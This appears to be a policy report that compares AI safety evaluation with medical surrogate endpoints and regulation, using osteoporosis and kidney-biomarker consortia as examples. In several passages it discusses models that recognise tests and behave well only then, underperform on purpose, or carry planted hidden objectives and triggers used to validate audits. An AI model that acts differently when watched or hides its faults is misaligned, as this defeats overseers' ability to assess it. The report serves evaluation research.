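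Questionnaires work better in medicine than in AI safety testing because patients are the best authority on their own pain, and a report of pain is close to being the outcome itself. A model that answers a hypothetical question is predicting its behaviour in situations it has not encountered, and it may be unable or unwilling to predict accurately. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators to prefer tests of deceptive behaviour to tests that rely on a model's self-reports.

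Testing agents directly is more expensive and still can't cover every use, because other companies can put a model into software that its developer has never seen. However, it may make models less likely to recognize a test. In *SayDo*, models' outputs included suspicion of being tested in 19% of dangerous tasks when they gave a single reply, but in only 6% when they acted step by step. Most of these remarks came from one model, so the pattern may not be general.

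### Models and tools that change

A drug company may test a molecule for many years, and the molecule it sells is the same one it tested. An AI developer may update a model within weeks, and other companies keep changing the tools around it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite work by Yao and colleagues in which a simple scaffold raised success on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. Jiang and colleagues found that better software around an unchanged model, OpenAI's o1-preview, raised the share of its machine-learning solutions that beat the median human from 13.6% to 59.1%.

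Medicine has some experience with products that change. According to the FDA's table, the agency can infer that a vaccine against H5N1 flu is effective from an antibody response, for example when a trial of a seasonal flu vaccine made with the same technology has linked that response to protection. The agency therefore does not need to wait for an H5N1 outbreak to test each new vaccine.

An AI developer could carry evidence from one version to the next in a similar way. Schultzberg's method assumes that the new change comes from the same population as past changes, with the same relationship between test scores and outcomes. Schultzberg calls this the method's strongest assumption. A reworded prompt may satisfy it if most earlier changes were also reworded prompts, but a new model trained with a different method probably would not.

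Developers can also monitor each version of a model for changes in behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) presents a tool for this, but calls models' recognition of tests the blind spot of any instrument based on behaviour. The tool measures this problem but does not remove it. Monitoring could show a regulator when to repeat a test, although a model that behaved consistently in tests might still have changed outside them.

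### Attackers, users and defenders

The effect of an AI model depends on what people do with its output, whereas a blood-pressure drug works on the body whether or not the patient understands it. People may also learn from the result of using the output and try something else.

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the Oxford trial of health advice to estimate how much this matters. They started with the models' accuracy at identifying conditions, then made the test more realistic in steps.

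| Setting | Accuracy | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete cases written by doctors | 95% | – |
| Single questions written by patients | 83% | 12 points |
| Conversations over several turns | 64% | 19 points |
| Decisions by real users | 34% | 30 points |

A better benchmark could reproduce the first two losses, which total 31 points. The last 30 points depend on what people do with the advice, so only a study with people can measure them. Raman and colleagues caution that the share attributed to each step depends on the order of the steps, and that the figures may not apply to other products. They propose a staged evaluation in which a developer starts with a benchmark, then tests its assumptions one at a time and re-evaluates the model. They also want benchmark designers to publish a card stating these assumptions, such as that the model's answer is the final decision.

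This works for users who want help and agree to take part. Attackers are harder to study because they look for whatever the test left out. In Yu and colleagues' exposure formula, the frequency of each kind of request is fixed, but if a safeguard blocks one route, attackers may make more requests of another kind. Defenders adapt as well, so a flaw that a model can exploit today may be useless after an update. Developers also respond to tests, especially once a score becomes a target.

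Surrogate endpoints in medicine can also become less reliable, as the one for bowel cancer did. But AI safety tests have the added difficulty that attackers deliberately look for weaknesses. A regulator could require an AI test to be repeated whenever the attacker or the defences named in its context of use change substantially.

### No shared biology

If a new drug lowers cholesterol in the same way as statins, doctors have a biological reason to expect fewer heart attacks. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) lists lower LDL cholesterol as a validated surrogate for this reason and because trials support it. The FDA decides whether to accept a surrogate partly based on how the drug works. For example, its table of surrogates lists the muscle protein dystrophin for one class of Duchenne muscular dystrophy drugs.

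Nobody has established a comparable reason to expect a safety score to mean the same thing across model families. Even the test questions may not work equally well on different models. Li and colleagues found that questions that measured one model's ability to recognise tests well could perform close to chance on another.

A plausible biological mechanism does not guarantee a reliable surrogate either, since the heart rhythm drugs had such a mechanism and still killed patients. *SurroPilot* (2026) notes that in cancer, the link between a surrogate and the outcome can vary substantially between groups of patients with different molecular features. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) warns that a surrogate that worked in one study may perform differently in a new group of patients with different characteristics.

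An AI regulator could learn from the surrogates that do not depend on one mechanism. The FDA's table labels blood pressure "mechanism agnostic" because drug developers can use it for drugs that work in many ways. For a comparable AI test, AI developers would need to show that the score predicts the outcome across several independently trained model families.

Researchers could also study what happens inside a model. If the same internal process produced deception in several model families, that would provide some of the support that biology gives to a drug surrogate. Uuk and colleagues doubt that this would be enough to predict behaviour in complex settings, just as knowing how a virus works is not enough to predict how far it will spread. Outside evaluators also often lack access to a model's internals.

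A test needs less evidence from real-world outcomes when it is closely connected to the harm. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group explains that a biomarker directly in the disease pathway may qualify as a surrogate without extensive clinical data. In hepatitis C, doctors consider patients cured if they have no detectable virus 12 weeks after treatment. A successful jailbreak is a similarly direct measure, because the tester sees the safeguard fail. A questionnaire about honesty is much less directly connected to the harm, so it needs more evidence.

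### Upper limits on harm

A surrogate endpoint usually estimates how much patients will benefit. A capability test can have the more modest purpose of showing that a model cannot carry out a particular attack. If the model cannot do so with good tools and no safeguards, it cannot do so for criminals, however many of them try. The test does not have to predict how much harm will occur, so it avoids much of the difficulty that attackers and defenders create.

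As with Zero Energy, a test shows only the least a model can do. To treat a model's failure on a test as an upper limit on harm, a regulator would need evidence that the model was trying and that no realistic amount of extra elicitation would change the result. Even then, the limit would apply only to harm that requires the tested ability. A model that cannot break into a network on its own may still help a skilled person do it.

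Medicine also has surrogates for harm. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group mentions Hy's Law, a pattern of blood results that predicts serious liver damage from a drug, and a longer QT interval, a change in the heart's electrical cycle that predicts a dangerous rhythm. These are better precedents for a capability test than cholesterol or blood pressure because they are meant to detect danger. But they predict a drug's effect on the patient who takes it, whereas a capability test has to cover what someone might deliberately do with a model.

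### What repeated testing can add

Unlike medical researchers, AI evaluators can make identical copies of their subject, run each copy thousands of times and randomly vary a single condition. No doctor can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, and *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* notes that some common measures of surrogacy may depend on untestable assumptions about how those two results are related. An evaluator can start the same model from the same point under both conditions and compare the results directly. Evaluators can therefore find out with little effort whether a new safeguard, tool or prompt changes a model's behaviour in the test.

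Repetition helps less with rare harms. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result should change an evaluator's estimate of a model's harm rate. If a model gives harmful answers either 1% or 0.5% of the time, and it gives none in 520 prompts, the size of a common benchmark, the odds that it has the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the odds by only 23%.

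More prompts extend the range to lower rates, but even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds when the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000. These calculations also assume that the answers are roughly independent. If detecting the test once leads a model to behave well throughout, thousands of good answers may provide little more evidence than one.

Skilled testing can be far more efficient. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red team succeeds in 90% of its attempts against unsafe models and 10% against safe ones. A single failed attempt by that team provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 0.1% harm rate. A team that succeeded 90% of the time against both kinds would provide no evidence, so a team's success rate alone does not measure its value. To measure both rates, evaluators need models they already know to be safe or unsafe.

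### Models with planted faults

Researchers can deliberately train a fault into a model. These "model organisms" may have a hidden goal, a trigger for bad behaviour or a tendency to underperform in tests. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can check whether an evaluator finds it. This makes possible a form of criterion validity that Uuk and colleagues had to set aside. Engineers do something similar when they check a medical scanner with a phantom, a test object whose contents they know.

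In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, described in *AuditBench* (2026), three of four teams found a model's hidden objective without being told what was wrong with the model. With so few teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. *AuditBench* extends the idea to a range of hidden behaviours and training methods, so researchers can compare auditing tools on the same models. It requires that the models not readily reveal their hidden behaviours when asked directly, because those that do are too easy to catch.

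Planted faults can also help researchers detect when a model recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses a model with a planted, visible habit that appears when it treats a situation as a test. Researchers can then detect unstated recognition, which they cannot do reliably with an ordinary model.

To qualify a method, an evaluator would have to test it on many faulty models and many sound ones without knowing which were which. If the method found the fault in all of 29 independently built faulty models, the evaluator could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of faults of that kind. Twenty-nine variants of one model would provide much weaker evidence. The evaluator would use the sound models to estimate how often the method raises false alarms.

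The main weakness of planted faults is that they may differ from faults that develop in ordinary training. Planting a fault might leave traces that make it easier to find, or damage the model in ways that a natural fault would not. Researchers are trying to make models with planted faults more robust, as in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), but they can plant only the faults they have thought of. A regulator could reasonably reject a method that misses planted faults. Even if a method detects them, the regulator would need further evidence that natural faults are no harder to find before accepting that method's finding of no faults in an ordinary model.

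## Building shared evidence in a consortium

Comparing test scores with real harm across many model families would take more data than any one AI company holds. It would also be hard to fund. Drug development has the same problem. Once the FDA qualifies a biomarker, every drug company can rely on it, including those that paid nothing towards the evidence. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good. A company that pays for the evidence cannot charge the others for using it, so each company has a reason to wait for someone else to do the work.

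SABRE, an osteoporosis project, shows how underfunded shared evidence can be. IFP reports that the project ran on about $2 million for more than a decade, at times with help from funders such as the National Dairy Council. A single large osteoporosis trial often costs more than $500 million, and SABRE's result could bring that below $100 million. The saving on one trial would be about 200 times the project's whole budget. Drug companies supplied most of the money but gave the work low priority, because qualification takes so long that a company may have finished or dropped its own drug before it can benefit. Companies do pay when they own the tool. IFP found two private sponsors trying to qualify liver stiffness as a surrogate endpoint, and both owned the technology for measuring it.

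The data are also divided among competitors, and estimating trial-level surrogacy requires many trials of different drugs. Merck supplied more trials to SABRE than any other company, but only 12 of the 55, and ten of those tested the same drug. AI developers are in a similar position, since each has its own test scores and records of misuse.

### Bone density and fractures

Osteoporosis makes bones weaker and more likely to break. Companies traditionally had to show that a new drug prevented fractures. Because fractures are infrequent, a trial might need 10,000 to 16,000 participants and run for three to five years or more. Doctors have measured bone density since the 1980s, and almost every osteoporosis trial records both density and fractures, so the evidence needed to test density as a surrogate endpoint for fractures already existed.

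In 2013 a group of academics set out to collect the trial data in a project called SABRE. The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), a US charity that runs research partnerships, and the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research (ASBMR) supported the project. SABRE's leaders told IFP that gathering the data was harder than analysing them. Some datasets had changed hands through mergers and licensing deals, so the team had to find out who owned them and then negotiate legal terms with each owner. Companies also could not share results from trials still under way.

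The FNIH Biomarkers Consortium's *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update* (2016, revised 2018) lists 55 trials with 155,189 participants. ASBMR's *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025) gives the final count as 52 trials and 160,000 patients, with data from about 15 companies. The collection included trials of drugs that never reached the market. Without them, the project team might have missed drugs that raised bone density but failed to prevent fractures.

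The main analysis, *Treatment-related changes in bone mineral density as a surrogate biomarker* (2020), used 23 placebo-controlled trials with 91,779 participants. The researchers compared each drug's effect on bone density over 24 months with its effect on fractures. The table gives the results for density at the "total hip", the scan region at the top of the thigh bone. The confidence intervals come from *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD* (Vilaca, Schini and colleagues, 2024).

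| Type of fracture | Trial-level R² (95% interval) | Smallest gain over placebo that predicts fewer fractures |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebral (spine) | 0.73 (0.33–0.84) | 1.43 points |
| Non-vertebral | 0.53 (0.11–0.72) | 2.13 points |
| Hip | 0.41 (0.02–0.65) | 3.07 points |

IFP calls this strong surrogacy because, for both vertebral and non-vertebral fractures, at least one density measure had an R² above 0.65. But total hip density, the measure the FDA eventually qualified, exceeds that threshold only for vertebral fractures. The 0.65 figure for non-vertebral fractures comes from the femoral neck, a smaller part of the hip. The threshold is only a convention, and Vilaca and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold is established. Under the German cut-offs for surrogate endpoints, all three associations would count as medium because the intervals are so wide.

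The hip result also shows that individual-level and trial-level evidence can differ greatly. In a study of 9,704 women, hip fractures were about ten times as common among the quarter with the lowest bone density as among the quarter with the highest. Yet across trials, drugs' effects on bone density explained only 41% of the variation in their effects on hip fractures.

The last column of the table is the surrogate threshold effect. It is highest for hip fractures, where the relationship is weakest.

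Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, also checked whether the relationship depended on how a drug works. For vertebral fractures, they found an R² of 0.73 with all drugs and 0.78 with only those that slow the breakdown of bone. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because only two trials of other kinds of drug had measured density at 24 months.

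### Twelve years to a decision

IFP dates SABRE's letter of intent to 2018, but the project's own filing mentions an original letter in 2016, before Congress created the current procedure. The FDA had accepted the qualification plan by 2022, when it gave the team $225,766 to complete the last stage, according to NIH RePORTER's *Regulatory qualification for DXA bone mineral density as a surrogate endpoint* (2022). ASBMR (2023) announced the final submission in November 2023. ASBMR (2024) reported that the FDA told the team in March 2024 to expect a ruling within ten months. The agency qualified the endpoint on 19 December 2025, about 11 months late.

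In July 2025 the FDA allowed Entera Bio to use bone density as the endpoint in its own pivotal trial, without waiting for the qualification. IFP objects that the programme was supposed to replace this kind of private negotiation.

The FDA qualified the percentage change in total hip bone density over 24 months as a measure for phase 3 trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. Trials that use this measure can now be much smaller, with perhaps 500 to 1,000 people. IFP also cites estimates that a trial would take less than 18 months, but the qualified measure requires following patients for two years.

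Small trials may miss rare side effects. Merck tested the drug odanacatib on more than 16,000 women. The drug met its goals for effectiveness, but Merck abandoned it after a later analysis found a higher risk of stroke. A trial of 500 women could easily have missed that risk.

Kawaguchi (2026) also points out, in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, that the qualification is about average differences between groups of patients, so it does not show that a woman whose density rises will avoid a fracture. Kawaguchi adds that a drug that works in a new way may need additional evidence.

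### Fluoride made bones denser and weaker

Fluoride is the reason for caution about new kinds of drug. In a trial published in 1990, researchers randomly assigned 202 women with osteoporosis to take sodium fluoride or a placebo for four years. Compared with placebo, fluoride raised bone density by 35% in the lower spine and 12% at the femoral neck. But the fluoride group had 163 new vertebral fractures and the placebo group had 136, a difference that was not statistically significant. The fluoride group also had 72 other fractures, compared with 24 in the placebo group, so fluoride appeared to make these much more common.

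Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues (1994), in *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*, later analysed the results by spine density. The vertebral fracture rate fell to 24 per 100 person-years as density rose from 0.6 to 1.2 grams per square centimetre, but it was 52 at 1.6 grams. Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues (2000) reviewed fluoride trials in *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis* and also found higher spine density but no fewer vertebral fractures. IFP explains that fluoride changes the mineral in bone, making it denser but more brittle.

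SABRE's dataset lists no fluoride drugs. The 12% gain at the femoral neck is several times the thresholds that SABRE calculated for the total hip, so a regulator looking only at density would have expected fluoride to prevent fractures. In their filing, the SABRE researchers proposed two safeguards for any new drug: animal studies showing that the bone was of normal or better quality, and a human trial showing fewer vertebral fractures. The FDA's announcement mentions neither. IFP argues that a drug like fluoride would not reach human trials today, because a company must first show in animals that density and strength rise together.

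An AI consortium could have the same blind spot if all its members trained their models in similar ways. A new training method might raise safety scores without making models safer, and the consortium could not detect this from its pooled data. It would need an equivalent of the animal studies, such as checking whether the test still finds planted faults in models trained by the new method.

### From rats to volunteers: markers of kidney injury

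The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium is a closer parallel to AI safety testing because it collected evidence about harm. Its host is the Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a nonprofit founded in 2005 to bring companies, regulators and universities together. Many drugs can damage the kidneys, and the consortium wanted to qualify proteins in urine that might reveal the damage earlier than the usual blood tests, such as serum creatinine.

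Between June 2007 and January 2008, the consortium sent European and US regulators the results of 43 short rat studies. The European Medicines Agency's *Final conclusions on the pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS experience* (2009) lists 20 from Merck, 19 from Novartis and 4 from the FDA. The researchers could examine the rats' kidneys under a microscope, which gave them a reliable standard of comparison. In the Novartis studies, a rat with damaged kidney tubules had an 89% chance of a higher reading on a marker called KIM-1 than an undamaged rat, compared with a 72% chance for creatinine.

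The pooled studies overlapped only in part. Merck and Novartis mostly used different strains of rat, and KIM-1 was the only new marker that all three groups measured. FDA's *BQRT Review of PSTC Nephrotoxicity Biomarkers* adds that only two toxic drugs, and no harmless comparison drug, appeared in all three sets of studies. The regulators also lacked evidence that the markers tracked an injury as it developed and healed.

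Regulators accepted the markers for a narrow use, which the FDA later widened. This is one of the few clear cases of a regulator expanding a tool's use in stages.

| Year | FDA decision | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Accepted seven urinary markers for voluntary use in rat studies, alongside standard tests | Not for routine monitoring of people |
| 2018 | Qualified a combined score from six markers for phase 1 trials in healthy volunteers, when a drug is suspected of harming the kidneys | For groups, not individual volunteers |
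| 2024 | Accepted a plan to qualify eight markers for adults with normal kidney function in early trials | Not yet a qualification |

FDA's *Review Submission of the Qualification of Seven Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity* (2008) left open the possibility of clinical use case by case and suggested studying people taking drugs already known to harm the kidneys. The consortium then worked with FNIH on human evidence. C-Path's *FNIH Biomarkers Consortium and Critical Path Institute Achieve the First Ever Qualification* (2018) lists six drug companies that helped pay for this work.

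The human data were modest. FDA's *Qualification Decision and Executive Summary* describes 76 healthy volunteers, who received no drug, and 39 patients with a cancer called mesothelioma, most of whom received cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage the kidneys. The volunteers' results showed how much the markers vary naturally. To use the combined score, a company divides each volunteer's later reading on each marker by the reading before treatment, after adjusting for how dilute the urine is. It then takes the geometric mean of the six ratios:

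score = (r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ × r₅ × r₆)<sup>1/6</sup>

If the average score for a group that received the drug is higher than natural variation would explain, the company investigates. A large change in one marker can have little effect on the score. For example, if KIM-1 rises fourfold and the other markers stay the same, the score rises by only 26%. The FDA therefore also asks companies to follow up any very high reading in a single marker or volunteer.

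The FDA restricted the score to healthy volunteers because the cancer patients' scores were outside the normal range even before treatment. It also limited the use because nobody had checked the thresholds on a second dataset. The FDA accepted these gaps because companies would use the score alongside the standard tests. In its review, the agency said the consortium had asked for a limited qualification partly to encourage more data collection.

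The next use is more demanding because it involves decisions about individuals. The FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Plan Determination Letter* (2024) accepted the plan but listed 15 points to address. One was that some samples in the consortium's confirmatory study had been stored for up to 46 months, although its own tests had found that the marker clusterin remained stable in frozen samples for only 3 months. The FDA also asked whether small measurement errors could add up to a false alarm or a missed injury. The consortium planned to submit its final package in mid-2025, according to C-Path's *FDA Accepts Qualification Plan for Urine Biomarker Panel to Allow Earlier Detection*, but the markers were not among the three biomarkers that the FDA qualified at the end of that year.

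Meanwhile, drug companies have started using the 2018 panel. C-Path (2026) announced a paper about its effect on real drug programmes.

### The working parts of a consortium

SABRE took years to get data-sharing agreements in place because it asked for the data after the trials were over. An AI consortium could avoid much of this delay by having developers agree in advance which scores, safeguards and incidents they will record and share. The agreement should cover models that a company tests but never releases, just as SABRE included drugs that failed.

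**A common protocol** is easier to set before the studies begin than to reconstruct afterwards. SABRE could combine old trials because bone scanning was already standardised. The team converted readings from three manufacturers' scanners to one scale and recoded all the data in one format. AI evaluators have no way to convert scores from one cyber test suite to another, so consortium members would have to run the same test in the same way. The joint tests by government institutes are an early attempt at this.

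A neutral host can hold data that competitors would not give each other. The University of California, San Francisco, kept SABRE's anonymised records on secure servers, and academics analysed the data. For AI, the host might be a university or a public institute that can protect dangerous material and trade secrets.

**Early contact with the regulator** helps a consortium collect the right evidence. After SABRE's first letter, the FDA advised the group to use the percentage change in density, which does not depend on the brand of scanner. In the kidney project, the FDA contributed its own rat studies. AI consortia can consult government institutes in the same way, but no regulator yet offers to qualify their tests.

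Competition law restricts what rivals may agree on or tell each other. Companies can usually cooperate on how to measure a risk, but sharing prices or launch plans could be illegal. In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the damages a joint research venture can face if it notifies the government. An agreement among AI developers not to release models that fail a shared test is especially risky, because it could look like an agreement to restrict supply. It would be safer for the consortium to produce the measurements and leave release decisions to each company or a regulator.

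Publication rules should prevent members from blocking unwelcome results. In the FDA's programme, applicants know from the start that the agency will publish the main parts of their submissions. An AI consortium would have to write a similar rule into its agreement, with exceptions only for details that would be dangerous or spoil the test if published.

### What AI bodies pool today

Four existing bodies have some of these parts:

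| Body | Who belongs | What members pool | What it has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Expert judgement and, under a 2025 agreement, private information about threats and vulnerabilities | Guidance on safety testing |
| MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate benchmark | Technology companies, universities and other organisations | Test prompts and grading methods | Its method, practice prompts and grades for named AI systems |
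| The consortium convened by NIST | More than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups when it began in 2024 | Expertise, under research agreements with NIST | Advice that feeds into NIST guidance |
| Coalition for Health AI | Hospitals, technology companies, universities and patient groups | Experience with AI tools in health care | Guidance and a standard "model card" for describing a tool |

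None of the four appears to have published a dataset comparing test scores with harm after release. They have worked mainly on agreeing how to test. Such an agreement would have helped the kidney consortium before its first rat studies.

The Frontier Model Forum's members have the most relevant data. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* draws on interviews and workshops with members' safety experts. It recommends testing whole systems as well as the underlying models, trying several prompt wordings and, in many cases, measuring how much a model adds to what people can already find through a web search. The advice is useful, but the paper contains no scores or incident records. The members' private exchange of threat information could become a source of outcome data if they recorded incidents in a common format and let outsiders analyse them.

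AILuminate comes closest to a common protocol. It tests how chat systems respond to prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm, and keeps the official test prompts hidden. A system's grade depends largely on how its rate of unsafe answers compares with that of a set of reference models. Buyers can use the grades to compare products, but the grades do not show how much less harm a better-graded system causes.

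The NIST consortium has the broadest membership and a public host, which would help it set rules that developers and their critics could both accept. The Coalition for Health AI's hospital members already record what happens to patients, so they could compare an AI tool's test scores with missed diagnoses or deaths. Such a study could show AI developers how to link a score to an outcome across many organisations, though it would not validate a cyber range.

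### What is harder for AI

Unlike a test for kidney injury, a detailed test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain information that is dangerous to publish. Experts still need to see the test to judge it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing some of the prompts and withholding the rest. A neutral host could also run the withheld prompts and give members only the results.

Keeping some questions hidden also helps detect leakage, where test questions end up in a model's training data. If the host divides the questions between the public and hidden parts at random, a much better score on the public part suggests leakage. Suppose a model gets 70% of the public questions right and 60% of the hidden ones. With 200 questions in each part, the standard error of the difference is about 4.7 points, so a 10-point gap is unlikely to be chance. With 50 questions in each part, the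 standard error is about 9.5 points, so chance could easily produce the same gap. Leakage also makes later scores in the shared record no longer comparable with earlier ones.

Confidential data about AI models is harder to share than confidential data about patients. SABRE could protect patients by removing their names and still analyse the records, because one anonymous patient among 150,000 is difficult to identify. There are only a few leading AI developers, so a model's scores and release date could easily identify it. Removing those details would protect the company but make the data much less useful. Researchers also need to know which safeguards were on and how much elicitation the testers did, and companies may regard both as trade secrets.

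AI researchers also have far fewer outcomes to study. One of SABRE's analyses included more than 14,000 fractures, but its estimate for hip fractures was still very imprecise because it came from only 14 trials. No AI consortium could collect thousands of major cyberattacks linked to known models. A more realistic first project would be to pool records of changes to jailbreak filters. If five developers each contributed 40 changes, the consortium would have 200 to compare with real-world results, though it would have to check each company's records separately before combining them.

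The members of an AI consortium may also be the companies whose models it tests. Drug companies in SABRE also had an interest in the result, because a cheaper endpoint would help them all. But academics reanalysed the individual patient records, and the FDA made the decision. AI developers would have a more direct conflict of interest if they helped choose the questions or the pass mark for a test that could delay their own models. They could still provide data, money and technical advice while the host kept the hidden questions, ran the analysis and published the results without needing their approval.

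## Who reviews AI safety tests and evaluators today

No regulator yet offers to qualify an AI safety test, but lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to regulate the people who run such tests. Governments could officially recognise a test, the organisation that runs it or the AI model itself, but most of the rules passed or proposed by early December 2026 apply to the organisation. American laws and bills often call such an organisation an independent verification organisation (IVO), meaning an outside body that a government recognises as competent to assess AI systems.

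| Rule | Status | What it recognises | Who decides | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law | Tests, but only if a future European standard covers them | Standards bodies and the European Commission | August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Evaluators | The AI company | August 2025 |
| EU Regulation 2026/1755 | Law | Experts who evaluate models for the Commission | European Commission | July 2026 |
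| California SB 813 | Law | Evaluators who apply | Government Operations Agency | Designation by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Law | Auditors, through a register | Government Operations Agency | Registration by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Auditors who meet general criteria | Not specified | 2028 |
| Connecticut pilot | Law | Up to five evaluators | Department of Consumer Protection | Passed in May 2026 |
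| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Evaluators | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | – |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, under revision | Evaluators | Department of Commerce | – |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Models, with IVOs doing the testing | Department of Commerce | – |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Models, with government testers | Department of Commerce | – |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Evaluators | Each company | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

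### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act comes closest to recognising a test. Companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The article doesn't name any protocol, but a company that follows a European harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the duties that standard covers. If such a standard specified a safety test, every developer could rely on that test, much as drug companies rely on a qualified biomarker.

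For now, companies can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. Fortune (2026) reported that they must also give outside evaluators free access. A company is exempt if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The first exemption depends on the company's own comparison of the two models, which an outsider would want to check.

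The Code also calls for valid, reproducible evaluations, but it does not set up a body to confirm that any particular test meets this standard. Fortune notes that the Act itself does not explicitly call for audits of companies' evaluation procedures.

The European Commission's AI Office has been working on what makes an outside evaluator qualified. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, provisionally planned for 15 July, on how independent and qualified these evaluators should be. "Qualification" here means an organisation's credentials, and the announced topic did not include approving tests.

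The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to state what access it wants and by when, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. This access may include the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its source code and everything the company's own employees can see. The Commission may also require the company to turn off logging, so that the company cannot watch the test or collect the test's hidden questions.

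When it appoints an expert, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare any interests and have adequate information security. The company can object to an expert but cannot choose one. The regulation contains no equivalent procedure for the expert's methods, so a fully independent expert could use a test that nobody has validated.

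### State laws in the United States

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the American laws and bills. California passed two of the laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. Under SB 813, an organisation can seek designation as an independent verification organisation (IVO) by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Documentation is a modest requirement, since an evaluator can document a method thoroughly without any evidence that its results predict harm. No AI company has to hire a designated IVO. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

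An earlier California law, SB 53, leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. It does not recognise tests or evaluators. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment.

Illinois is the only state in the comparison that requires outside audits. Under SB 315, large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, must undergo one every year from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the companies, but Kalkar and colleagues found no authority in the law to decide who meets these criteria. *United States*, a law firm's summary by Tam, describes the reviews as compliance audits. Such an audit can establish that a company ran the tests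 it promised to run, but those tests may be poor.

Connecticut's pilot lets the state choose up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. A company whose system passes can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit. If the test is poor, a court might give weight to a favourable finding that the evidence does not justify. Kalkar and colleagues place the pilot in HB 5222. Other sources on Connecticut refer to SB 5, a broad AI law that the governor signed in 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). HB 5222 and SB 5 may be separate laws.

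Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. An Ohio bill, HB 628, focuses more on methods than most. Under it, the state's attorney general would license IVOs that show their methods are rigorous enough for the risks they assess, and could revoke a licence if the methods became obsolete.

### Bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, independent verification organizations (IVOs) licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would audit frontier models for catastrophic risk twice a year. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

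The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a new official in the Commerce Department would license the IVOs. Every very large developer, meaning one with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would have to retain an IVO. Kalkar and colleagues describe the IVO's assessment as taking place every six months, but the summary describes it as ongoing. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model.

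The IVO would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. A safety test measures neither the benefits nor the chance of a disaster outside the test, so the IVO would have to estimate both.

Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, praises the bill for not mandating one testing method. Competing evaluators could improve their methods, and the government could revoke an evaluator's licence if its work proved unreliable in practice. This flexibility is useful because tests can go out of date within months. But two licensed IVOs could use different tests and reach different conclusions about the same model, and their licences would not show which was right. Real catastrophes are too rare for the government to check evaluators' conclusions against them. The bill asks CAISI to develop evaluation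 frameworks and standards, which could partly address this problem.

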